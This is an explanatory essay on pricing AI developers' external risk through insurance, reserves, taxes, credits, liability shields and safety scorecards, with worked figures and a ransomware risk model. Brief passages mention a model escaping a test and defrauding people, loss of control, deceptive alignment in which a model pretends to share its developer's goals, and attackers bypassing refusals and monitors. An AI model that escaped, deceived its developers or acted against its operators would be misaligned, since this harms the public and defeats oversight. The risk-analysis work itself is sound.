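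None of the products covered the combined losses of many policyholders when a single model fails. That risk is serious because three developers supply over 80% of the models that businesses use. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary AI policies exclude losses from faults in the underlying model. The exclusion would protect insurers, but premiums would no longer reflect the risk from the developer's model. A hospital's policy would cover mistakes in how the hospital set up its AI system, but the hospital or its patients would bear losses from the model's own defects unless the developer paid.

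AI developers have trouble buying liability insurance. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic can't get enough to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face, which involve far smaller harms than the catastrophes experts warn about.

Trout and colleagues propose covering catastrophic losses in layers, as the US does for nuclear accidents. There, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. For AI, a safety rating could set each developer's share of the middle layer. The government would also need to charge a fee for its own layer, perhaps based on surveys of experts.

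### Bank examiners' grades and deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a US bank fails, already charges each bank an insurance premium that depends partly on a confidential grade. Under a system known as CAMELS, examiners grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

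The FDIC applies a yearly rate to a bank's assets minus its equity. These are the rates for established banks with less than $10 billion in assets, under the schedule that took effect in January 2023:

| CAMELS grade | Yearly rate | Premium on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.025–0.18% | $250,000–$1.8 million |
| 3 | 0.04–0.32% | $400,000–$3.2 million |
| 4 or 5 | 0.13–0.32% | $1.3 million–$3.2 million |

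A bank of this size might earn around $10 million a year, so the difference between the lowest and highest premiums is large enough to affect how it behaves. But the overall grade sets only the range of rates, and a formula that includes financial ratios sets the rate within it. The ranges overlap, so a bank graded 2 can pay more than one graded 4.

The FDIC could base its formula on experience, because almost 500 US banks failed between 2008 and 2013 alone. A rater of AI developers has no comparable record of catastrophes. Bank examiners also have legal access to a bank's books, while most outside testers of AI systems see what the developer chooses to show them.

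From 1996 to 2006, the law largely barred the FDIC from charging well-run banks while its fund was above a target size. More than nine in ten banks paid nothing, so the premium no longer gave most banks a reason to take fewer risks. A fund for AI catastrophes could reach its target after a few quiet years, so its premiums should depend on risk and not on the fund's balance. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has a simpler flaw, which is that most of its money comes from a flat tax per barrel that doesn't depend on how careful a company is.

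### Capital reserves

Banks also have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs the losses if borrowers default. The international Basel III rules require more of this capital for riskier assets. A July 2026 proposal would similarly require each AI developer to hold a reserve equal to a share of its revenue from tokens, the small units of text that developers bill for.

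The developer still owns the reserve but can't invest it in chips or staff. The yearly cost is therefore what investors could have earned on the money elsewhere:

yearly cost = reserve × cost of capital

The table applies the proposal's illustrative tiers to a developer with $50 billion of token revenue and a 10% cost of capital.

| Tier | Reserve, as a share of token revenue | Reserve | Yearly cost |
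|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow system with formally verified limits | 1–3% | $0.5–1.5 billion | $50–150 million |
| General model that has passed standard tests and outside red-teaming | 5–10% | $2.5–5 billion | $250–500 million |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $10–17.5 billion or more | $1–1.75 billion or more |

A developer that moved from a 20% reserve to a 10% one would free $5 billion and save $500 million a year. If the reserve earned 4% in government bonds, the saving would fall to $300 million. It might be smaller still, because investors accept a lower return from a company that holds more safe assets.

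These sums are large enough to influence a developer, but the tiers are a poor guide to external harm. The reserve depends on revenue, so a free model or one that a company uses only internally requires none. The lowest tier requires formal proof that more than 80% of outputs are correct, but a correct output can still be dangerous, such as working code for breaking into an airline's systems. The proposal describes verification alone as insufficient and adds red-teaming, behavioural tests and openness about how the model works.

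One critic objected that banks hold capital because their failure directly damages the financial system, whereas people who worry about AI mostly fear extinction or the loss of livelihoods. The author replied that those dangers matter more, but that policymakers can control the financial side. He also argued that developers would not save for possible fines on their own, because idle money lowers the return to shareholders.

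The objection correctly describes the purpose of bank capital, but a government could still use a reserve to charge for risk. The bigger problem is that a reserve adds nothing to what victims can recover. The hypothetical developer already has $200 billion in assets, and a $17.5 billion reserve only turns part of that into bonds. The reserve would help if the developer's other assets lost their value after a disaster, as shares in an AI company well might, and if the law gave victims first claim on it. Even then, it would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

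A refundable deposit would need no forecast of harm. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest that a developer could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems within a set period. This could work for moderate harms that courts tend to miss, such as leaks that cost each victim too little to sue over. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer that expects to lose everything if one happens has little reason to care about the deposit too.

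### Taxes, tax credits and government contracts

A corrective tax comes closest to the ideal charge and needs the most exact grade. The rater has to estimate expected harm in dollars, and the tax office has to defend that estimate when the developer appeals. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a rougher approach, with surcharges that rise in steps for AI that threatens public safety and repayment of tax benefits the developer has already received. The rater would only have to choose the right step, though wide steps have the same drawback as broad grade bands.

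Rewards are easier to pass into law than penalties, at least in the United States. For that reason, Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recommends several rewards, starting with a tax credit for safety research. The credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a reason to work on rare diseases and led to hundreds of new treatments. Arbel argues that AI companies likewise have plenty of money but spend too little of it on safety. He notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave the team 1–2%.

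A research credit could work in the running example. The safety measure costs $300 million, which is $100 million more than it is worth to the developer, so a credit for a third of the cost would just close the gap. But the grade would have to prove that the money went to safety and that the developer wouldn't have spent it anyway. Drug regulators have an easier job because they can count patients, and US law generally defines a rare disease as one with fewer than 200,000 patients in the country. Safety research has no such test. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, so ordinary product research can look like safety work.

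Arbel answers that companies would be foolish to redirect modest safety subsidies into capability research, given how much they already spend on it and the damage it would do to their reputations. But a company could claim more credit without redirecting anything, by describing more of its planned research as safety work on its tax return. With a credit of a third, relabelling $300 million of spending would bring in $100 million without making anyone safer. Arbel and his co-author Mirit Eyal propose audits to prevent this, and the credit's success would depend heavily on how good those audits were.

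Arbel would also give a tax credit to buyers of certified AI, for example 10% of what they spend on tokens. Foreign developers that wanted American customers would then have a reason to seek certification, just as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to qualify for US energy-efficiency credits. That partly solves the problem that a national tax can't reach foreign competitors. For this credit, the grade would have to prove that a certified system does less harm to outsiders than the one the customer would otherwise have bought. Arbel's suggested criteria include resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals, but raters have no settled test for that.

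Buyer credits would also cost taxpayers money and increase the use of AI. A 10% credit on $50 billion of certified sales would cost $5 billion a year. If certified systems were 5% safer per task but the lower price led customers to use them 10% more, expected harm would rise by about 4.5%. A tax on uncertified systems would favour certified ones without encouraging more use overall.

Governments could also favor safer suppliers when they buy AI. Arbel proposes a "Safety Charter" whose members would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data. For this to work, the grade would have to cover harm to the public, not only how well the product works for the agency. He cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as evidence that federal contracts matter even to leading developers. That dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that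 the department would not use its model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, so a government buyer may also penalize a developer for being cautious.

### Tradable credits

Cap-and-trade reduces pollution cheaply because it lets firms decide among themselves who will cut. Bornstein and Bedi describe the simplest way to hand out permits, which bases them on past emissions:

A = γ × H

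A is the number of permits a firm receives, H is its past emissions, and γ is a fraction below 1. Suppose two firms each emit 100 tonnes and γ is 0.8, so each gets permits for 80. The first can cut emissions for $20 a tonne and the second for $80. If each cuts 20 tonnes, the total cost is $2,000. If the first instead cuts 40 and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, the total cost is $800, and total emissions are still 160 tonnes.

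Most schemes calculate a firm's free permits by multiplying its output by a benchmark, such as the carbon dioxide released per tonne of steel. A firm that emits less than the benchmark has permits to sell. Bornstein and Bedi want a cap-and-trade system for AI computation, to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. Computation suits a cap because regulators can count it and the resulting emissions are interchangeable.

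A regulator can't count a developer's expected harm at the end of the year, because in most years no catastrophe will have happened. Equal amounts of expected harm also aren't always interchangeable. A million small frauds and a tiny chance of a pandemic may have the same expected harm, but society would probably not want to trade one for the other.

Trading would also spread the effects of an inaccurate rating. Suppose a rater underestimates a developer's expected harm by $500 million, and the developer sells the $500 million of credits this frees up. A second developer buys them and adds $500 million of real expected harm. Under a tax, the same mistake would undercharge the first developer but would not entitle the second to cause more harm.

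A cap on computation would avoid the measurement problem because regulators can measure computation. It might slow the largest training runs, but it would mainly reward efficiency. A dangerous model that runs on fewer chips is still dangerous, and it may be harder to control because more people can afford to run it.

### Protection from lawsuits

Liability protection removes a cost that developers already bear, whereas a charge makes them pay for harm they now impose for free. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding certified developers from lawsuits over misuse by others, and having the private certifiers audit them every year. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew its certificate. It would still be liable for its own accidents, such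 as a model that escaped from a test and defrauded people.

Ball argues that courts are the wrong place to deal with misuse of a technology as general as AI. Nobody can sue the phone company over a fraud committed by telephone, or the power company over a crime committed with electricity. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells water that gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be responsible for everything done with it. Lawsuits are also wasteful, because only about half the money that defendants pay reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the US scheme for vaccine injuries. Ball also fears that a single bad ruling could set the American AI industry back by more than a month.

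The comparison with a phone company is weaker than it looks, because AI developers monitor how people use their models and ban accounts for misuse, while a power company can't tell which customers are using electricity to commit a crime. Developers can often reduce the harm at reasonable cost, which is the usual reason for making someone liable. Ball's argument is stronger for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor their use.

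Whether the bargain helps outsiders depends on what the private body requires. Suppose all the risk in the running example comes from misuse, and the developer would face strict liability without the certificate.

| | Developer's yearly cost | Expected harm | Part that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no safety measure | $400 million | $2 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Certificate that requires the measure | $300 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
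| Certificate that doesn't require it | Nothing | $2 billion | $2 billion |

If the certificate requires the measure, the developer saves $100 million a year and victims bear $600 million less, even though they can no longer sue. If it doesn't, the developer saves $400 million and victims bear $400 million more. The developer would therefore prefer the easier certificate, and Ball wants several private bodies to compete for its business. He relies on the government commission to revoke the licence of a body that ignores violations.

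Even a strict certificate discourages safety measures it doesn't require. Suppose the developer discovers a second measure, which costs $50 million a year and halves the remaining risk. Under ordinary liability, the measure would save the developer $100 million, so the developer would adopt it. With the certificate it saves nothing, so the developer waits until the private body makes it compulsory. A government could restore the incentive by combining the certificate with a risk-based charge on the remaining $1 billion of expected harm. The second measure would then save the developer $500 million a year. The charge would go to the government, however, and victims would be paid only if the law passed the money on to them.

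## What current ratings of AI developers measure

Two public scorecards of AI developers explain their grading in enough detail for an outsider to check it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on a wide range of public evidence about their safety work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, grades only what twelve companies have written in their safety frameworks. Both mostly measure how carefully a company manages risk and give much less information about how much harm its systems are likely to do.

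### Seven reviewers and 37 indicators

The Summer 2026 edition of the index is its fourth. It has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether independent experts can test a model before its release |
| Current harms | 9 | The company's record of safety incidents and how it responded |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company sets measurable thresholds for action |
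| Existential safety | 4 | Whether it has a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | How well its whistleblowing policy protects staff |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether it publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, so the grades don't cover models released since then. It used company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey, but the other four companies did not. The institute cannot check the companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are true.

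Seven outside experts then graded the evidence. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford. Each expert graded only domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.

The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total regardless of how many indicators it has. If reviewers weighed the indicators within a domain evenly, each of the four governance indicators would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators 1.7%.

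| Company | Score | Overall grade | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Scores are rounded down to the nearest letter grade. A B- starts at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02.

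Reviewers who choose the weights themselves can respond to facts that a fixed formula would miss. For instance, Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. However, reviewers may not treat companies alike. Six of the nine companies have pursued defense work, yet according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much this lowered Anthropic's grade or how much it would have lowered the others'.

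A bad grade may also just reflect a lack of evidence. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F or close to it for risk assessment mainly because they gave reviewers little or nothing to assess. They may run good tests in private or none at all, and the expected harm is very different in the two cases. It could still make sense to base a charge on the worst case when a company discloses little or nothing, since that would give it a reason to publish.

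### From a sentence in a policy to a score

SaferAI used to grade companies on all their public documents. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes this earlier scheme, which scored companies out of 5 and found all of them far from strong risk management. SaferAI later restricted itself to safety frameworks, partly because big companies publish more and so have more chances to score. It also wanted to grade commitments that still stand, and a research paper from 2022 might describe a good testing method that the company has since dropped.

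The latest version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each framework on 65 criteria, which SaferAI adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A phrase like "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can identify the specific judgments they disagree with.

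One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company has stated, at least in words, its risk tolerance, which is the most risk it is willing to accept. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. In it, Anthropic promises to keep risks "below acceptable levels" but doesn't define what is acceptable. Anthropic does name capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. SaferAI treated these triggers as an implied tolerance and gave Anthropic 25% on this criterion.

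Meta got 75% on the same criterion because it lists specific outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without explaining what that means.

Anthropic's 25% then passes through several layers of weighting:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a tolerance | Average of 25%, 0% and 0% | 8.3% |
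| Stating it and having a process for setting it | 80% × 8.3% + 20% × 0% | 6.7% |
| Risk analysis as a whole | 35% × 6.7% + 65% × 29% | 21% |
| The whole framework | Average of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% | 34% |

The two zeros in the first row are for criteria that require numbers, one for giving a probability for each harmful scenario and the other for expressing the tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. The 29% is for turning the tolerance into thresholds that trigger action. Stating a tolerance in words counts for about 2.3% of the overall score, so matching Meta's 75% on it would have raised Anthropic's overall score by 1.2 percentage points.

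SaferAI checks whether a commitment exists but doesn't judge how good it is. A developer that said it would accept a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage in each area of risk could get full marks for stating its tolerance. It could then score higher than a rival that accepts far less risk but hasn't put a number on it. Scoring this way is a sensible way to encourage openness, but it would be a poor basis for an insurance premium.

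Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon got 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed, so its score applies to the earlier policy.

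SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of every other company on every criterion, three times the median score of 18%. This is good evidence that companies could promise more without inventing new practices. The combined score is highest for governance, at 75%, where companies can borrow practices from older industries. It is only 39% for risk analysis, and 23% for the part of risk analysis that covers setting a risk tolerance. Copying would therefore help least with the main numbers needed to set a risk-based charge.

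### Averages and weakest links

Someone has to decide how to combine all these scores, and that decision can matter more than the evidence. Anthropic's six letter grades in the index are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Their average is

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

which is a C+. The official score is 2.66 because the institute averages the unrounded domain scores. If the weakest domain set the overall grade, Anthropic would get a D+, its grade for existential safety.

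The two rules also differ in which improvements raise a developer's grade. Under the average, Anthropic could reach a B- by gaining about a quarter of a point in any domain, including information sharing, where it is already strongest. If the grade were based on the weakest domain, Anthropic could raise it only by doing better on existential safety.

The weakest-domain rule prevents a company from offsetting a serious gap with good work elsewhere, but it hides a lot of information. Six of the nine companies would get an F. Meta would get the same grade as Mistral, even though Meta's average is four times as high, and Meta's progress in other domains wouldn't count until its existential safety grade rose.

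Other proposed ratings use different designs. The 2024 grading rubric for safety frameworks would give a separate letter grade for each of its broad criteria, such as robustness. The paper that proposed it did not grade any companies, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that such broad criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, proposes assurance levels that reflect how much confidence an outside audit can support. The weakest part caps the overall level, so thorough work in one area can't make up for a gap in another.

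SaferAI mostly averages scores, but it takes the highest one when a company can reach the same goal in different ways. A company can earn its score for protecting a model from theft through either its own security measures or outside verification. Anthropic got 40% for its own measures and 25% for verification, so its score is 40%.

None of these rules reflects how harms from different sources add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's systems cause $200 million of expected harm a year through misuse and $1 billion through loss of control, meaning AI that acts against its operators' wishes. Halving the first prevents $100 million a year and halving the second prevents $500 million. Both improvements get the same credit under an equal average, and only one gets any under a weakest-link rule. A rater who wants to set a charge should estimate the expected harm from each source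 and add the results.

Averages are especially misleading when safeguards work in layers. If a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and a monitor catches 90% of the rest, 1% get through. If the monitor stops working, 10% get through. Expected harm rises tenfold, but the average success rate of the two layers falls only by half, from 90% to 45%.

### What the indicators are evidence of

For deliberate misuse, a simple estimate of yearly harm multiplies four numbers:

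expected harm = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × added chance of success × damage

A model's uplift is how much it adds to a misuser's chance of success. To fill in the formula, a rater needs to know how many people try to misuse the model, how well its safeguards hold, what it can do and how bad the result would be.

The index's 37 indicators provide only some of this. The table below roughly sorts them by the kind of evidence they use, though a few could go in more than one row.

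| Kind of evidence | Indicators in the index | What it adds to an estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 10 | What the developer intends to do, if it keeps its word |
| Practices | 22 | Whether it does work that may reduce risk |
| Test results | 4 | How the model behaves under test |
| Capability | 0 | How much the model could help an attacker, or do by itself |
| Realised harm | 1 | What has already gone wrong |

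All 65 of SaferAI's criteria assess what companies promise, because SaferAI reads only their safety frameworks. Companies sometimes break those promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of xAI, which committed to share its evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model's properties and test results).

Practices are better evidence than promises, but some relate more closely to harm than others. Testing a model before release can reveal a danger in time to fix it. Disclosure helps a rater find other evidence, but it doesn't stop an attack by itself. About eight of the index's 22 practices are forms of disclosure or public engagement, including answering the institute's own survey.

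The four indicators that use test results are scores on safety benchmarks, which cover areas such as honesty, fairness and refusing harmful requests. One reviewer described passing them as "basic functionality," and the Future of Life Institute treats them as a minimum standard. A model that refuses ordinary harmful requests may still comply after an attacker spends a week trying to bypass the refusals. A thief who gets a copy of a model can remove its safeguards, but the institute can't grade how much companies invest in preventing theft because they rarely disclose it.

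The index has an indicator for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with tasks such as cyberattacks. Developers get credit for running the tests, whatever the results. That makes sense if the aim is to grade how careful developers are, since rewarding only reassuring results would give them a reason to test less. But a rater who wants to estimate harm also needs to know the results.

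The most useful evidence of uplift would come from trials that compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model. The index has an indicator for these trials, but none of the nine companies ran one on the flagship model the institute selected. SaferAI found a similar gap in the twelve companies' frameworks. None expresses risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability, so all got 0% on that criterion.

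SaferAI also gives little weight to some evidence that an insurer would want. Whether a company ranks its risks by severity and probability makes up 0.6% of the total score, slightly less than the 0.8% for language showing a strong commitment from the company's leadership. Cohere has the highest score of the twelve companies for ranking risks, 75%, but this adds less than half a percentage point to its overall score, which is the lowest.

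The index has one indicator for realised harm, which covers harm to users as well as external harm. Reviewers cited lawsuits that accuse OpenAI of contributing to a user's suicide, and reports that people had used xAI's Grok to create nude images of others, including children. Only the second kind of harm falls on people who never used the product. A rater who sets a charge for external harm would have to separate the two and leave harm to users to consumer law.

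### Careful developers with dangerous models

A careful developer of a very capable model can impose more risk than a careless developer of a weak one. These invented figures apply the formula to one of each:

| | Careful developer, very capable model | Careless developer, weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 1% | 100% |
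| Added chance of success | 1% | 0.001% |
| Damage from a successful attack | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected harm per year | $1 billion | $100 million |

The careful developer stops 99% of attempts and would deserve a much better grade for care. It still imposes ten times as much expected harm as the careless developer, because its model is a thousand times more useful to the attackers who get through. It would have to stop 99.9% of attempts to bring its expected harm down to the careless developer's level. If charges depended on the care grade alone, the careless developer would pay more despite imposing less expected harm.

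The careful developer can also prevent more harm through further safety work. If it halves the share of attempts that get through, it prevents $500 million of expected harm a year. If the careless developer installs safeguards that stop half of all attempts, it prevents only $50 million. Grades for care tend to make the careless developer's improvement look bigger because it starts with no safeguards.

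The developer with the best grade may not impose the least risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for under $50 a run. Anthropic has the best grade in the institute's index. Mistral has the worst, and nothing in the index suggests its models can do anything similar. We can't tell from the grades which company imposes more risk. Anthropic restricts and monitors access to its most capable models, but Mistral has released many of its models for anyone to download, so it can't monitor how they are used.

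The index uses capability only to decide which companies to include. For this, the institute relied partly on a public leaderboard of model performance from April 2026. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time. Having a more capable model doesn't lower an included company's grade.

This is a reasonable choice for a scorecard meant to encourage better practice. Developers can change their practices more easily than they can give up capable models, and a grade that fell with every technical advance might only reflect which developer was ahead. For pricing, though, the rater has to adjust the grade for both the model's capabilities and the amount of risky use.

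### Company, model or deployment

Raters also differ in what they grade. The index grades companies, although some of its evidence comes from tests of their flagship models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any individual model performs, and describes them as more useful for comparing vendors' governance than for ranking products. The research group FAR.AI instead ranks individual models by how much it would cost an attacker to get past their safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

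The case for grading companies is that their managers decide how long to test, how much to spend on security and whether to delay a release, and that the companies would pay the charge. A company grade can also remain useful when a new model replaces the old one, and it can cover what happens before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after a period of broad use inside the company. A rating that began with the public release would not cover that period.

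But a company with several safe products can get a good grade even if another of its products is dangerous. The grade also depends heavily on which parts of the company the rater looks at. SaferAI, which looks only at frameworks, puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

Grading models gets closer to the source of the harm. A rater can give several models the same test under the same conditions, which is impossible with something like company culture. But the results can go out of date quickly because developers keep updating their models and safeguards. A model's safeguards may also differ between customers. A developer might let vetted security researchers ask questions that it blocks for everyone else, and one grade would not describe both arrangements.

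Grading deployments, meaning specific uses of a model with their safeguards, gets closer still. A model can do much less damage answering questions about train times than helping to choose military targets. But the developer may not know enough about a use to describe it, let alone rate it. In June 2026 a reporter asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system.

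A large developer has too many business customers for a rater to assess every deployment. The rater could instead group deployments by type of use, estimate the expected harm from each group, and add up the estimates to calculate what the company owes. Tests of the model would show what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The company's governance record would help where tests provide little evidence, such as on whether the company is likely to fix a newly discovered weakness quickly.

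The developer's bill should not include every harm that happens in a deployment. If a hospital turns off a safeguard against the developer's advice, charging the developer for the resulting harm would do little to make the hospital more careful. If anyone can download a model, its developer can't list the deployments, so the rater would have to estimate from outside how many people use it for each purpose. The rater would also have to test the model without its safeguards, since some users will remove them.

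## Estimating expected harm and testing whether a rating predicts it

A risk-based charge depends on a probability, and a rater can be badly wrong about it for years without anyone noticing. Credit raters check their grades by grouping borrowers by grade and counting how many in each group later fail to repay. If the grades work, borrowers with lower grades default more often.

### Counting defaults

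S&P Global, one of the largest credit raters, reports that 0.34% of the companies it graded AAA, its top grade, defaulted within five years. Its annual default study (S&P Global, 2025) found that 130 companies with a grade at the start of 2024 defaulted that year, and that 97 of them had started the year in the lowest group. Predicting defaults within a year is an easier test of a rating than predicting them over five years, because a company about to run out of money usually shows signs of trouble by the start of the year.

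The rater also summarizes how well its grades rank companies by default risk in a single number, the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if the grades sort companies no better than chance and 100% if every company that defaulted had a lower grade than every company that didn't. S&P Global reports a one-year Gini coefficient of 77% for companies in emerging markets.

Setting a price takes more than a good ranking, though. Of the structured finance products (bundles of loans such as mortgages) graded AAA, 3.49% defaulted within five years, ten times the rate for companies with the same grade. An insurer that charged both groups the same premium for AAA would have badly mispriced at least one of them, even if the grades had perfectly ranked the risks within each group.

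### Why catastrophes can't be counted

Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Together they should cause about one every 20 years. The chance that they cause none in 20 years is

0.99^100 = 37%

If five developers each had a 0.2% risk of causing a catastrophe in any given year, the chance of 20 years without one would be 82%. That is only about twice the chance if each had a 1% risk, although the lower risk would justify a fifth of the charge. To rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence, a rater would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years with five developers. Ruling out a 0.1% risk would take about 600 years with five developers.

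A single catastrophe wouldn't tell us much about the grades either. If it came from the worst-graded of the five developers, the rater would look accurate, but random grades would also have put that developer last one time in five. By then the developers would have replaced their models many times, so the record would mostly describe systems that nobody uses any more.

### Harms that happen often enough to measure

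Fraud, data theft and account hijacking are common enough that a rater can check its grades against the number of incidents. If two developers' models get the same amount of use, and attackers misuse one developer's models in 100 incidents and the other's in 200, the difference is unlikely to be luck, though a difference between one incident and two easily could be.

The incident counts are the weak point in these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate AI risk. Participants complained that incident reports rarely describe which AI capabilities the attackers used, that sources differ widely on the damage, and that developers may publicize their successes and leave out their failures. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped find them. AI's contribution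 to attacks will become harder to measure as criminals use it more widely, because few attacks without AI will be left for comparison. Insurance claims are more reliable because insurers check the loss before paying, but they leave out uninsured harm.

Cybersecurity ratings are a useful precedent. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan other firms' internet-facing systems and grade their security, and enough firms suffer breaches to test the grades. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan found that firms with lower Bitsight scores had more incidents. Bitsight supplied the scores and uses this finding to sell them, so the finding is not independent evidence. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, a 2015 academic paper by Yang Liu and colleagues with some funding from the US government, tested a classifier trained on 258 signs visible from outside a network, such as misconfigured servers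 and outgoing spam. The classifier flagged 90% of the organizations that had incidents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound, but they would still be very useful to an insurer setting premiums. Suppose 20 firms in 1,000 have a breach each year. The classifier would flag 18 of them, along with 98 firms that have no breach, so about five in six of its warnings would be false. But a flagged firm would have a 16% chance of a breach and an unflagged one a 0.23% chance, a difference of nearly 70 times.

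AI raters could run the same kind of test on common misuse. A rating that predicts common misuse wouldn't necessarily predict catastrophes, because different safeguards prevent each. For example, a developer might have excellent fraud detection but poor protection against theft of the model.

### A ransomware estimate, step by step

A rater has to estimate the probability of a rare harm by combining estimates for its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps: choose a scenario, break it into stages, estimate the harm without AI, pick test scores that indicate what AI can do, estimate how AI changes each stage, and combine the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, the nonprofit that grades safety frameworks, led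 the work.

In one scenario, gangs of about ten people break into firms with 75–250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. They copy the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. These are the estimates for a world without AI:

| Input | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75–500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Range given for each stage only |
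| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000–$400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000–$1.5 million |

With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the expected harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine stages, each given that the gang has got that far. Murray and colleagues put the chance of getting in at 60%, of running malicious code at 50%, of gaining administrator rights at 70%, and so on through to encrypting the files.

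The number of gangs shows how much the total depends on guesswork. Murray and colleagues started from about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware and assumed that 200 were gangs of the right size and skill. They estimated that 40% of these gangs attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten. If the true number is between 1 and 40, the total could range from $10 million to $410 million, even with the other inputs unchanged.

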